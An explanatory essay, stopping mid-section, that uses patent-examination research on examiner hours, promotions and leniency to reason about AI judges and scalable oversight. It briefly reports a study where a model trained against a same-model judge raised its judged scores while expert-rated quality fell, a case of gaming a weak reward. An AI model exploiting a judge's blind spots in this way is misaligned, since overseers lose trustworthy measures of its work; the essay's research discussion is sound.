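# What patent examination data teaches about AI judges of superhuman outputs

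## How patent examination works and how it compares with AI judging

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years. Examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) are engineers, scientists and other technical specialists. An examiner reads an application, compares the invention with what was already public, and decides whether to grant a patent. The examiner had no part in developing the invention and has a limited number of hours to judge it. Researchers can follow these decisions for decades through appeals, lawsuits and later patents.

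AI developers now have a similar need for examiners. Language models produce code, proofs and research plans faster than people can read them, and sometimes at a level few people can follow. Developers therefore often use an AI judge, which is a model that scores another system's output or decides whether it is acceptable. Patent examiners' long record may show how such a judge is likely to go wrong and which checks would catch its errors. How far this evidence applies to AI judges depends on the details of both procedures.

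### One application, start to finish

A patent application has two main parts. The specification describes the invention and explains how to make and use it. The claims, each a single sentence, define what the patent would cover. *The patent examination process* (Smith, 2024), a USPTO training course, gives an example with two claims. Claim 1 covers a vehicle with four wheels, a fabric top, and a seat. Claim 2 covers the same vehicle with a heated steering wheel.

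Contractors first sort each application by technology, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Intellectual Property* (2025). The application then goes to an examiner in the matching art unit, a group that specialises in one technology. The examiner reads the application and works out what the claims cover, giving their words the broadest reasonable meaning that fits the specification. The examiner then searches for prior art, the already public material against which the office tests an invention. Prior art can be a patent, a thesis, a video or a blog post, in any language.

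The examiner applies four tests. The eligibility test excludes laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. A claim fails the novelty test if a single earlier source describes everything in it. It fails the obviousness test if the differences between the claim and the prior art would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. For this test, the examiner may combine several sources. The disclosure test requires a thorough and clear description of the invention.

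Suppose the examiner finds a Conestoga wagon, the covered wagon of the American frontier. It is a vehicle with four wheels, a cloth top and a seat, so claim 1 fails for lack of novelty, even though the wagon looks nothing like the inventor's car. Claim 2 passes the novelty test because the wagon has no heated steering wheel. The examiner also finds a publication about an SUV with one. In Smith's analysis, combining the two would not have been obvious, because a wagon has neither a steering wheel nor electrical power, and a vehicle technician would have no reason to add a heated steering wheel.

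Suppose the examiner had instead found a document describing a 1957 convertible with a cloth top. Claim 1 fails as before, but claim 2 now fails too, because a technician would have good reason to fit the convertible with the SUV's heated wheel. The verdict on claim 2 changed only because the examiner found a different document, since the invention, the claims and the law are the same in both versions.

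The examiner reports the result in a first office action, a written opinion that gives the reasons for any rejection. The applicant replies with arguments, amendments or, most often, both. If the examiner cited only the wagon, the applicant would probably give up claim 1 and keep the claim with the steering wheel. After a second examination, the examiner either allows the claims or issues a final rejection.

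After a "final" rejection, the applicant can pay for continued examination and start another round. Such requests have risen sharply, according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*. Once the examiner has rejected any claim twice, the applicant can also appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB), where three administrative judges review the record, and from there to the courts. A determined applicant can contest a rejection for a long time, whereas a grant normally ends the examination.

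### Why unfinished work becomes a grant

Under the novelty section of the US patent statute (*Title 35* of the United States Code), a person "shall be entitled to a patent unless" one of the listed bars applies. The burden therefore falls on the patent office, so an examiner who wants to refuse a patent must produce evidence and state a ground.

*In re Hans Oetiker* (1992), decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, shows how much an examiner must prove to meet that burden. Oetiker applied to patent an improved metal hose clamp with a hook. The examiner rejected it as obvious by combining Oetiker's own earlier patent with a plastic hook-and-eye fastener for clothing. The court reversed the rejection because nobody had shown that a person trying to fasten a hose clamp would look to garments for a solution. It also restated the general rule that the applicant gets the patent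 if the examiner cannot make out a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify refusal unless the applicant answers it.

The rule for ties has weaker support. Judge Plager wrote in a concurrence that an applicant should win when the evidence is evenly balanced, but the majority did not adopt this view. Smith teaches something closer to the reverse, that the evidence for patentability must be more convincing than the evidence against it.

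The office has no "not fully checked" outcome. An examiner who stops searching before finding the convertible has no ground to reject claim 2, so the applicant gets it. The resulting patent looks the same as one that followed an exhaustive search. Granting an invalid patent in this way is a false pass, meaning that the judge accepts an item that fails the standard. In a false rejection, the judge rejects an item that meets the standard, as happened to Oetiker.

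The two errors also differ in who notices them. A rejected applicant has a written reason to dispute, a motive to dispute it and a way to appeal. An applicant who receives an invalid patent has no reason to complain, and a competitor with a motive to object may not appear for years. We would therefore expect hurried examination to produce mostly false passes, most of which go unnoticed.

Developers can choose a different default for AI judges. A developer who tells a judge to look for faults, and to pass the output if it finds none, has chosen the same default as the patent office. If the developer instead tells the judge to fail anything it cannot confirm, incomplete checking will lead to false rejections. These also do harm, but the system under review or its user has a reason to report them.

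### Scale and hours

At the end of fiscal year 2024 the USPTO employed 8,944 examiners. That year it received about 527,000 new applications, or roughly 59 per examiner, and granted about 365,000 patents. Some of those patents came from applications filed in earlier years, so the ratio of grants to new applications, 69 percent, is not the office's pass rate (the share of items that a judge accepts).

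Examiners have about 20 hours per application on average, and GAO estimates that they spend 40 to 50 percent of that time searching. That gives them eight to ten hours for the search that determines whether a claim like the heated steering wheel is allowed. The total time depends on the technology and the examiner's rank. In GAO's example, one examiner gets 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for satellite communications. A junior examiner gets 30.2 hours for the same fishing lure, more than twice as long as the most senior examiner gets.

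A junior examiner needs a primary examiner's approval before sending out an action, while primary examiners sign their own work. So the examiners with the least time per case also have the least supervision of each decision, although supervisors still review a sample. The office measures output in units called counts. A first office action earns 1.25 counts, and each later step earns at most 0.5. One examiner told GAO that examiners get four hours for a final rejection, even when the applicant has rewritten every claim.

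These figures describe 2024. The office has since cut examiners' time to shrink its backlog, according to Sughrue Mion's *USPTO Update* (2025). GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* reports that by November 2026 the office was requiring examiners to review more applications, had reduced their training and had expanded its use of AI search tools. The backlog fell from about 838,000 applications in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026. The office also wants to give examiners AI agents (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). Decisions from these years onward will increasingly mix human and machine judgment, so the older records are cleaner evidence of how people judge.

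### AI judges and outputs that people cannot check

Developers use AI judges at three points. In training, the judge's score serves as the reward, so the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. In evaluation, a judge grades a finished model's answers, often because there are too many for people to mark. In review, a judge checks a piece of work, such as a change to a program, before anyone relies on it. A judge that mistakenly passes a bad output in review lets through that one output, but in training the same mistake can teach the model to produce more like it.

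The hardest items to judge are superhuman outputs, whose correctness people cannot establish by inspection in any practical amount of time. An output can meet this definition without being clever, and it may still be checkable in other ways. For example, in 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude had written in 11 days. Readers do not have to follow every line of such a proof, because a program verifies the steps. AI judges matter most where no such program exists.

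Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors at a task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2022) proposed a way to study it before such systems existed. Experimenters pick tasks that specialists can do but ordinary people and current models cannot. They then have ordinary people attempt the tasks with a model's help, and mark the results against the specialists' answers. In a first trial on two question-answering tests, people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without its help.

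In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one small model to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write plans for research experiments. No program can grade either task. A judge built from the same model as the writer supplied the reward, and a stronger model stood in for a scarce human expert. When Haiku trained against its original judge, the expert's scores for its plans rose and then fell, and Haiku gained only 39 percent of the improvement that the expert's own grading could produce. The story writer gained only 8 percent. Retraining Haiku's judge on the expert's written critiques recovered the full improvement with a tenth as many expert gradings.

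Ye and Benton also distinguish outputs that are too difficult for any person to judge from those that an expert could judge but that a model produces too fast or that each take too long to assess. Their experiment deals with the case of too many outputs, and patent examination mostly does too. The pressure on examiners is growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, notes that applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting.

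### Matching the parts

Others have made similar comparisons. The blogger yondonfu, in *Supervising unreliable experts*, compares scalable oversight to the way organisations supervise fallible specialists through reporting lines, peer review and retrospectives. The closest precedent is *The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models as patent examiners to study why patent decisions vary. Applying lessons from human examiners to AI judges requires a further inference, which rests on five rough correspondences.

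| Patent office | AI judging | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per application | Computing budget per judgment | More hours require more examiners; a developer can raise a computing budget overnight |
| Promotion to primary examiner | Update to a new version of the model | Promotion changes one examiner at a time; an update can replace every copy of the judge at once |
| Art unit | Panel of AI judges | One member of an art unit examines each application; every member of a panel judges the same output |
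| Applicant, who amends after a rejection | Trained model, which training adjusts after each score | An applicant answers written reasons over a few rounds; training can run through 100,000 scored samples |
| Later challenge before the PTAB or a court | Later evidence, such as a failed experiment or a software fault | Challengers choose which patents to attack; later evidence reaches mainly the outputs that people use |

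The first two rows are the most useful because each describes something that changes while the standard for acceptance stays the same. If examiners grant more patents when they have less time, a developer has reason to test whether an AI judge passes more outputs when it has less computation. The patent data cannot predict the result of that test, because a person short of time and a model short of computation may fail in quite different ways.

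### Where the comparison breaks

Given enough time, an examiner can usually understand an invention, partly because the disclosure test lets the examiner refuse an application that doesn't explain it clearly. There are exceptions. Examiners told GAO that they receive applications on technologies, such as CRISPR gene editing, that were not prevalent when they got their degrees, and some applications combine more fields than any one examiner would know. Still, examiners' main shortage is time. A trained model doesn't have to explain its output clearly unless its developer requires it to, and its explanation may be as hard to check as the output. Patent examination data is therefore direct evidence about judging outputs that are too numerous to check, but only indirect evidence about judging outputs that nobody could understand.

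Examiners' errors are also partly independent. Thousands of people with different educations and habits will not all miss the same document, so one examiner's mistake is a weak predictor of the next one's. Copies of a single model may make the same mistakes, and instructing them to behave differently may not help much. Jang and colleagues cite findings that simulated agents with different labels often converge on similar outputs. Examiners' errors are only partly independent because they share a manual, a set of search tools and a classification system. For example, if the office classifies an application under the wrong technology and then grants it, later examiners who search the correct category for prior art are likely to miss that patent.

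The remaining difference favours AI judges. A developer can run an AI judge on the same case many times, wiping its memory between runs and changing one condition at a time. An examiner who has read a case cannot come to it fresh again, and the office normally records only one examiner's decision per application, so no one observes what a colleague would have decided.

An AI judge can be rerun on the same cases with different instructions, as Jang and colleagues did with 100 cases that applicants had appealed to the PTAB. They had 14 simulated examiners decide each case. All 14 ran on the same language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and differed mainly in five numbers in their instructions, for traits such as strictness and seniority. With every number at its neutral setting, 41.6 percent of decisions were favourable, meaning either a grant or a call for amendment. Raising strictness alone from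 0.50 to 0.85 cut the figure to 8.0 percent. The most lenient profile, which combined several traits, reached 99.5 percent.

As the team acknowledges, some of this follows from the design. The instructions told strict examiners to resolve uncertain evidence toward rejection, so only the size of the effect is a finding. The team also reports that the PTAB's real decision fell within the range of simulated ones in 99 of the 100 cases. That is a weak test of realism, because if some examiners accept almost everything and others reject almost everything, the range will include either answer in nearly any case. The strictness result is more informative about AI judges. Changing one number, with a short rule attached, moved the same model's favourable rate by 33.6 percentage points on identical evidence. For a human examiner, researchers have to estimate the equivalent figure from decisions on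 different applications.

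## What happens when examiners get less time

Promotions at the patent office make it possible to estimate the effect of giving examiners less time. A promoted examiner gets a higher salary and fewer hours for each application, but applies the same law to the same kind of invention. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (2014, journal version 2017), the law professors Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through these cuts and found that they granted more patents after each one. Later studies, most of them by the same pair, test whether the lost time is the cause and whether the additional patents are bad ones.

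### The same examiners with fewer hours

The office ranks examiners on the federal General Schedule (GS) pay scale. For an application in artificial intelligence, it allotted 45.1 hours to an examiner at grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours to one at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the least complex fields, it allotted 19.7 and 10.2 hours. According to Frakes and Wasserman, a promotion usually cuts the allotted time by 10 to 15 percent, although in both of these fields the last two steps each cut it by only 7 to 8 percent.

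They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward that had been granted or abandoned by July 2012. They obtained each examiner's grade and years of service through Freedom of Information requests. Supervisors distribute applications within an art unit more or less at random, so a promotion should not change the quality of the applications an examiner receives.

A simple comparison of senior with junior examiners would still mislead. If strict examiners tended to quit early, the senior ranks would be more lenient even though nobody had changed. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, using this regression:

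GRANTₐᵢₖₜ = α + μᵢ + λₜ + θₖₜ + β·GSᵢₜ + δ·EXPERᵢₜ + φ·Xₐᵢₖₜ + εₐᵢₖₜ

Here a is the application, i the examiner, k the technology and t the year of the decision. GRANT equals 1 if the examiner granted the patent and 0 otherwise. The examiner fixed effect, μᵢ, is a separate constant for each examiner that accounts for any permanent tendency to be strict or generous. The year fixed effect, λₜ, accounts for anything that affected grant rates across the whole office in a given year, such as a new director's policy. GS marks the examiner's grade at the time, with GS-7 as the baseline. The β for GS-14 is the difference between an examiner's grant rate at GS-14 and the same examiner's rate at GS-7, after accounting for office-wide changes. Only some versions include the terms for technology trends (θ), years of experience (EXPER) and traits of the application (X), such as whether the applicant is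 a large company. The last term, ε, is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

The average grant rate in the sample was 68 percent. In the version of the analysis that included only examiner and year effects, the rate rose at every step in grade, by 2.8 percentage points from GS-7 to GS-9 and by 19.0 points from GS-7 to GS-14. The increases were smaller in other versions.

| Version of the regression | Rise from GS-7 to GS-13, in points | Rise from GS-7 to GS-14, in points |
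|---|---|---|
| Examiner and year effects only | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| Adding experience, in two-year blocks | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| Adding application traits and technology trends instead | 10.4 | 14.4 |
| The same, also allowing for continued examination | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| Balanced panel: only examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14 in the period | 5.9 | 9.3 |

The balanced panel uses the same examiners for every promotion. In the other versions, different examiners supply the evidence for different promotions, so differences between them could be mistaken for a change in behaviour. But the balanced panel is a much smaller sample of 48,460 applications, all from examiners who rose quickly, and its margin of error runs from about 4 to 15 points.

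Frakes and Wasserman also estimated that if every examiner had a GS-7 examiner's hours, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 points, or 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. This projection uses the 19-point version, the largest of the five, so it is better read as an upper estimate.

### What examiners stop doing

A higher grant rate could mean more false passes, or examiners might be getting better at recognising inventions that deserve a patent. To find out, Frakes and Wasserman looked at which parts of the work examiners did less of.

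Obviousness rejections take the most time, since the examiner usually has to find several documents and justify combining them. Obviousness made up 45 percent of the grounds for rejection on average, and its share fell by 4.4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Rejections on eligibility, which need no search, did not decline. Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, examiners rather than applicants supplied 54.5 percent of the prior art cited in granted patents, and that share fell by 4.0 points.

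These changes are in the expected direction, but the measures are crude. The data record whether an application received an obviousness rejection, but not whether the rejection was good or how many claims it covered. The search measure leaves out every application the office refused.

The evidence on the additional patents is mixed. Owners must pay periodic fees to keep a patent in force, and they tend to stop paying for patents that are worth little. After four years, owners were 22 percentage points less likely to renew patents that an examiner had granted at GS-14 than patents the same examiner had granted at GS-7. After eight years, the gap was 42 points. Frakes and Wasserman reason that if adding patents to a set lowers its average quality, the added patents must be below average.

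That reasoning is sound, but it can't explain the whole eight-year gap. A rise of 19 points to a grant rate of 68 percent or more means that at most 28 percent of a GS-14 examiner's patents are additional ones. Even if owners let all of those lapse, the renewal rate would fall by at most 28 percent, but Frakes and Wasserman report a fall of 47 percent. Something else must contribute, and part of it may be that the estimate doesn't account separately for experience and covers only patents issued between 2002 and 2005.

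Citations from later patents to the examiner's patents provide weaker evidence. They rose by about 5 percent between GS-7 and GS-11, then fell back close to their starting level. Frakes and Wasserman give more weight to the decline because the lowest grades received slightly more applications from small companies and individuals, whose applications might be weaker on average.

Renewals and citations measure a patent's value, but a worthless patent can still be valid. Decisions by other patent offices come closer to measuring validity. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, a later set of slides, Frakes and Wasserman examined about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also sought protection in Europe and Japan. The foreign offices were 7 percentage points less likely to allow an invention when the American examiner had been at GS-14 rather than GS-7. This is better evidence than renewals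 or citations that the extra grants include false passes.

### Taking leniency drift apart

Leniency is how readily a judge accepts items given the same evidence, and leniency drift is a change in leniency over time for items of the same quality. An earlier study by Lemley and Sampat found that patent examiners' grant rates rise steadily with years of service. This looks like leniency drift, but it could also come from cuts in hours, because examiners tend to be promoted as they gain experience, and promotion reduces the time they get for each application.

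Every examiner gains one year of experience per calendar year, so once the regression has a constant for each examiner, a steady effect of experience looks identical to a steady trend across the whole office. Frakes and Wasserman handled this by grouping experience into two-year blocks and assuming that experience makes no difference within a block. Their estimates of the effect of experience depend on that assumption.

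In those estimates, an examiner with two or three years of service has a grant rate 7.6 points higher than a new examiner at the same grade. The difference peaks at 8.1 points in years four and five, then shrinks, and disappears by year fourteen.

Suppose an examiner starts at GS-7 and reaches GS-14 in the sixth or seventh year. Based on the coefficients, the examiner's grant rate would then be 18.1 points above its starting level, with 10.8 points from promotions and 7.3 from experience. If the examiner is still at GS-14 in year fourteen, the grant rate would be 10.9 points above its starting level, with nearly all of the increase from promotions.

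A second analysis tracked examiners year by year within each grade, from GS-12 up. Their grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell if they stayed at the same grade, whereas gradual softening would have produced a steady rise. New GS-14 examiners had a grant rate about 11 percentage points higher than new GS-12 examiners. The rate had dropped by 2 points by their fifth or sixth year at GS-14, and it was about 7 points lower from the ninth year on. The share of obviousness rejections fell at promotion and then recovered.

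Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners keep learning how to build a good rejection, but that each promotion cuts into the time they need for it. Higher pay is a poor alternative explanation, because examiners also get raises within a grade, while their grant rates fall.

Later in an examiner's career, most of what looks like gradually growing leniency comes from a series of cuts in examination time. The effects of promotion and experience are harder to separate in the first few years, because only 16 percent of examiners who had held grade GS-7 stayed there for more than a year. The evidence from GS-12 and GS-13 also relies on the minority who waited a long time for promotion, and those who were promoted faster may have behaved differently.

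An office's leniency can also change without any individual examiner becoming more or less lenient. In *Patent Office Cohorts*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) compared examiners by the year they were hired. After adjusting for experience, grade, technology and the year of the decision, they found that the 1993 recruits' grant rate was about 11 percentage points higher than that of examiners hired in the late 2000s. The timing matches changes in how the office treated new examiners. It launched a stricter quality programme in 2003 and 2004, and the raw grant rate of the 2004 recruits was 8 percentage points lower than that of the 2003 recruits. In 2007 it began giving all new examiners eight months of formal training, up from two weeks before 2006.

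Examiners apparently keep the standards of their first years. When a more lenient generation retires, the office's overall grant rate falls even if the remaining examiners decide exactly as before. The overall rate therefore reflects at least examiners' hours, their experience, the make-up of the staff and current policy.

### Less time or less supervision

A serious alternative to the lost-time explanation is that examiners might grant more after promotion because their decisions get less review. Some GS-13 examiners earn partial signing authority, which lets them issue first office actions without a senior colleague's approval, and at GS-14 examiners can sign everything themselves. The last two promotions therefore remove a re-review, meaning a second judgment of an item already decided, as well as some of the hours.

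Frakes and Wasserman answer that grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. They concede that supervisors may have informally relaxed as examiners moved up. But supervisors would have to relax abruptly at each promotion and tighten again over the following years to produce the sawtooth in grant rates. It is also unclear why examiners who were merely shirking would cut back most on obviousness rejections.

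These are good arguments that supervision does not explain everything, but they do not show that it plays no part. In the version with examiner and year effects only, 5.5 of the 19.0 points come at the two promotions that loosen supervision. In the version that allows for experience, 5.8 of the 10.8 points do, which is more than half. Yet those two promotions cut hours the least. For an application in artificial intelligence, the allotment falls by 39 percent between GS-7 and GS-13 without signing authority, then by 15 percent on the way to GS-14. If only hours mattered, the last steps should have had the smaller effect, unless each lost hour hurts more when few are left. The promotion data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

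### A closer test on drug patents

A cleaner test would change only the hours examiners get. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, found something close to such a test in pharmaceutical patents, where they could also check each American decision against a European one.

A drug usually has several patents. The primary patent covers the active ingredient. Secondary patents cover features such as the dose or the way a patient takes the drug, and because companies file them later, they can keep cheaper generic versions off the market for longer. An examiner can search for an active ingredient directly by its chemical structure. For a slow-release version of a known drug, the examiner has to look for any document that would have given a chemist reason to make one. Cutting examiners' time should therefore harm the examination of secondary patents more than that of primary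 patents.

Frakes and Wasserman used the European Patent Office's decision on the same invention as a marker of validity. The European office applies similar standards, spends more time on each application and examines in teams. It makes mistakes too, but its decision does not depend on the American examiner's grade. It allowed 84 percent of the secondary patents with a European counterpart and 93 percent of the active-ingredient patents.

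They then compared the patents that examiners issued in the year before a promotion with those they issued in the year after. The European allowance rate fell by 9.7 percentage points for secondary patents and by 2.3 points for patents on active ingredients. The smaller drop could easily be chance, although that sample had only 162 patents.

The quarterly rate was flat before the promotion, dropped when it happened, stayed low for several quarters and then slowly returned to its old level. Examiners seem to have adapted to having less time. Alternatively, they may have taken extra care before the promotion and relaxed for a while afterwards. Frakes and Wasserman doubt this, because examiners whose patents did better in Europe were not promoted noticeably faster, so extra care would have gained them little. The drop was also smaller where the European office had acted first and the American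 examiner may have had its search report to work from.

The best evidence on the effect of time itself comes from February 2010, when the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, without requiring a promotion. The European allowance rate for secondary patents rose afterwards, with no sign of an earlier upward trend, while the rate for active ingredients did not change. Because all examiners got the hours at once, another event in 2010 could in principle explain the rise, but only if it affected secondary patents and not active ingredients. Together with the promotion results, this makes it unlikely that supervision alone explains the findings.

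### Deadlines and busy years

Fewer hours per application lead to more grants, but deadline pressure can lead to more initial rejections. Examiners have to earn a set number of work credits every two weeks. *Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) found that examiners completed nearly half of their first reviews on the last day of that period, and that they were much more likely to reject applications on that day. Examiners later reversed many of these rejections, and the last-day applications became patents about as often as the others.

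Frakes and Wasserman call these "shotgun" rejections. An examiner in a hurry might cite an article that plainly does not describe the invention, get credit for the rejection, and examine the application properly after the applicant replies. The examiner can correct a hasty rejection in the next round, but a grant would be final. Some examiners may also have saved difficult cases for last, which would produce a similar pattern. But the bunching grew stronger when examiners started working from home, which fits procrastination better.

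Given this finding, the expectation that hurried examination mostly produces false passes holds for the final decision but not for an earlier stage, where rejecting is quick and reversible. There, a hurried examiner makes false rejections instead, and the main harm is a wasted round of review.

In 2011 the office began to reward examiners for finishing each step quickly, with quarterly bonuses of up to 0.75 percent of salary. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, found that last-day reviews promptly fell by about half and that the day of the review stopped predicting its result. Spreading the same work more evenly made examination faster, but examiners made neither more nor fewer mistakes when judged against European decisions.

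Workload is another way to measure time pressure. Shu, Tian and Zhan (2022), in *Patent quality, firm value, and investor underreaction*, studied 3.74 million patents issued between 1981 and 2010 and called an examiner busy if they had issued many patents that year. Among listed companies' patents, those from busy examiners received fewer later citations. In a small set of 189 PTAB trials, judges were more likely to invalidate patents from busy examiners.

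An examiner who issues many patents may be lenient rather than busy. For part of the sample, Shu and colleagues could count every application an examiner had acted on, including rejected ones. This count had a correlation of 0.74 with the number of patents issued, so the two share only a little more than half of their variation. More convincingly, when the same examiner's workload jumped, the quality of that examiner's patents declined. Another of their tests assumes that examiners follow the stock market and that a crash in one applicant's share price draws their attention away from other companies' applications.

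Lawsuits are also an ambiguous measure of patent quality. Shu and colleagues count an owner's infringement suit as a sign of a good patent, and they find fewer suits over patents from busy examiners. In the drug study, Frakes and Wasserman count litigation as a sign of a doubtful patent, and they find more of it after examiners are promoted. Each reading is defensible in its own setting, since generic manufacturers prompt most drug cases by challenging a patent. But litigation depends on how much money is at stake as well as on whether the patent is valid, so each result is weak evidence on its own.

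### Whether more time is worth the money

The patent office may be right to give examiners little time, even if this leads them to grant invalid patents. The law professor Mark Lemley made this argument in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001). Very few patents end up in court, so if examiners studied every application carefully, most of their work would go to patents that nobody will ever enforce. It may be cheaper to let courts look closely at the few that matter.

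The argument depends on quantities that Lemley had to guess. He assumed that doubling examiners' time would reduce both the number of patents and litigation costs by 10 percent, and double what applicants pay their lawyers. From the promotion data, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that the office would issue 27 percent fewer patents and that litigation costs would fall by 44 percent. They saw no good evidence that lawyers' fees would rise.

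Doubling the hours examiners get would cost the patent office about $660 million a year. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that it would save $904 million: $491 million in court costs, $112 million in PTAB proceedings and $301 million in applicants' legal fees. Legal fees would fall because examiners with more time seem to need fewer rounds. Without that saving, the total is $603 million, which is less than the cost. To be cautious, Frakes and Wasserman count the saving on fees as zero when they compare their figures with Lemley's. The estimate for court costs is also shaky, ranging before discounting from $432 million to $2.3 billion, depending on how much they assume is at stake in the average case.

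Lemley's conclusion could still be right if we count only administrative costs, even though he probably greatly underestimated the effect of examination time. The stronger case for longer examination rests on harms these calculations leave out, such as the higher prices and blocked research that bad patents cause.

Drug patents allow a rough estimate of the harm from higher prices. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that giving examiners 50 percent more time for one year's secondary drug patent applications would cost about $20 million and save $32.2 million in litigation. The margin of error on the saving runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so it might not cover the cost. But generic drugs would also reach the market a combined 16.9 years earlier across all the drugs affected, and consumers would gain about $3.9 billion.

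Part of this calculation supports Lemley, because by their estimate litigation would have caused 68 percent of the earlier patent expiry anyway. But generic manufacturers have an unusually strong motive to challenge patents, and in fields without such challengers the courts probably catch fewer bad patents.

However, companies that expect shorter monopolies may develop fewer drugs. The reform would prevent between 0.15 and 1.1 new drugs, depending on which study of drug development is used. If it prevented 1.1, the loss would outweigh the consumers' gain if a new drug is worth more than $3.5 billion to society. With 0.15, that threshold rises to $26 billion. Frakes and Wasserman leave open whether the loss would outweigh the gain.

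Applied to AI judges, Lemley's argument implies that a quick check is enough if a more careful one follows for the items that matter. A developer who reviews code quickly and then tests it thoroughly before release has that second check. A judge that supplies the reward in training usually has no such check, because each mistaken score has already shaped the model by the time anyone reviews it.

### When an AI judge's budget changes

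The design of the patent studies, which compares the same judge on comparable items before and after the change, carries over to AI judges. Frakes and Wasserman had to rely on near-random assignment to make applications comparable from one year to the next. An AI judge can decide the same outputs at both budgets, so the difference in pass rates is the effect of the budget, apart from random variation between runs. Repeating the runs will show how large that variation is.

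The developer should know which of those outputs are good and which are bad. If a smaller budget raises the pass rate equally for both, the judge has become more lenient. If bad outputs gain more than good ones, the judge has also become worse at telling them apart. The developer should also check the reasons the judge gives for its rejections. Examiners cut back most on the rejections that took the most work, which an overall pass rate would not have shown.

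Promotions at the patent office changed examiners' allotted hours and supervision together, and a million decisions were not enough to separate the two effects completely. A developer will have the same difficulty after installing a new version of an AI judge, lowering its computing budget and dropping human re-review in the same week. To help separate the effects, the developer can test all eight combinations of the old and new settings on the same outputs.

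Live pass rates are a poor substitute for such a test because they also change when the mix of outputs changes, or when a new version of the judge starts with different standards, as each generation of examiners did. Developers also can't count on a model recovering as examiners did a few quarters after losing hours. The examiners had learned to work faster, but a model whose weights and instructions stay fixed can't learn from one judgment to the next.

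## How much examiners differ, in leniency and in skill

The promotion studies compared examiners with their earlier selves, but examiners also differ from one another. Two examiners' grant rates may differ because one is more lenient or because one is less skilled, meaning worse at telling good applications from bad. To separate leniency from skill, researchers need comparable applications and a way to find out which decisions were right. They have come fairly close to the first but have had much more trouble with the second.

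Cockburn, Kortum and Stern began *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (2003) by interviewing about 20 current and former examiners and as many patent attorneys. One interviewee said that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners." When the Clinton administration encouraged examiners to treat applicants as customers, some changed how they dealt with applicants' lawyers and others did not. In many mechanical art units, one examiner handled nearly every application in a narrow field, so a colleague who wanted to check the work would have had to learn the field first.

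The team then collected nearly 300,000 patents from 196 examiners. The examiner's identity accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in how often later patents cited a patent, 8 percent in approval time, and 3 percent in number of claims. Technology explains part of this, since patents in a busy field collect more citations whoever examines them, but examiners still differed after the team adjusted for technology and year. We can't tell from these figures which examiners were lenient, because the data contain no refused applications.

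### Veterans and newcomers

Lemley and Sampat included the refusals in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012). They followed the original applications filed in January 2001 until June 2008. By then, applicants had received a patent or given up in 9,846 cases. They compared examiners in the same art unit who had different lengths of service.

| Examiner's years of service | Grant rate | Share of grants made without any rejection | Earlier patents the examiner cited, per grant |
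|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 66.3% | 10.5% | 6.6 |
| 2–4 | 5.7 points higher | 6.0 points higher | 0.3 fewer |
| 5–7 | 11.0 points higher | 11.1 points higher | 1.0 fewer |
| 8 or more | 11.2 points higher | 13.3 points higher | 1.7 fewer |

Veterans might grant more because they are quicker to spot the patentable part of an application and steer the applicant toward it. Lemley and Sampat doubt this, since a grant without any rejection involves little steering. Another possible explanation is that careful examiners leave the office early for better jobs. About a fifth of the examiners had left by the end of 2006, but they did not cite prior art in a clearly different way from colleagues with similar experience. Cuts in allotted time, which this study did not measure, probably explain much of the pattern.

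Individual examiners differed far more than these averages suggest. The art unit alone accounted for 18 percent of the variation in how many earlier patents an examiner cited. Art unit and examiner together accounted for 53 percent, after a correction for the large number of examiners.

### Who gets which application

When applications are assigned at random, every examiner in an art unit receives about the same share of good ones over hundreds of cases, so any lasting difference in grant rates must come from the examiners. If a supervisor instead gave the most promising applications to veterans, veterans would grant more patents than newcomers even if everyone applied the same standard.

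Lemley and Sampat interviewed roughly two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors about how applications were assigned to examiners. Within a technology subclass, most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, which the office issues in order of arrival. A minority gave the oldest waiting application to whichever examiner had just finished one. No interviewee described considering an application's merits before assigning it. Lemley and Sampat also found that experienced and new examiners received applications of similar length, filed in a similar number of countries.

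Several later studies treated assignment within an art unit as practically random. Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, tested that assumption on 2.7 million applications and 12,338 examiners, and rejected it. One of their tests uses a divergence index, which they calculate for each technology subclass:

D = Σᵣ sᵣ × ln(sᵣ / wᵣ)

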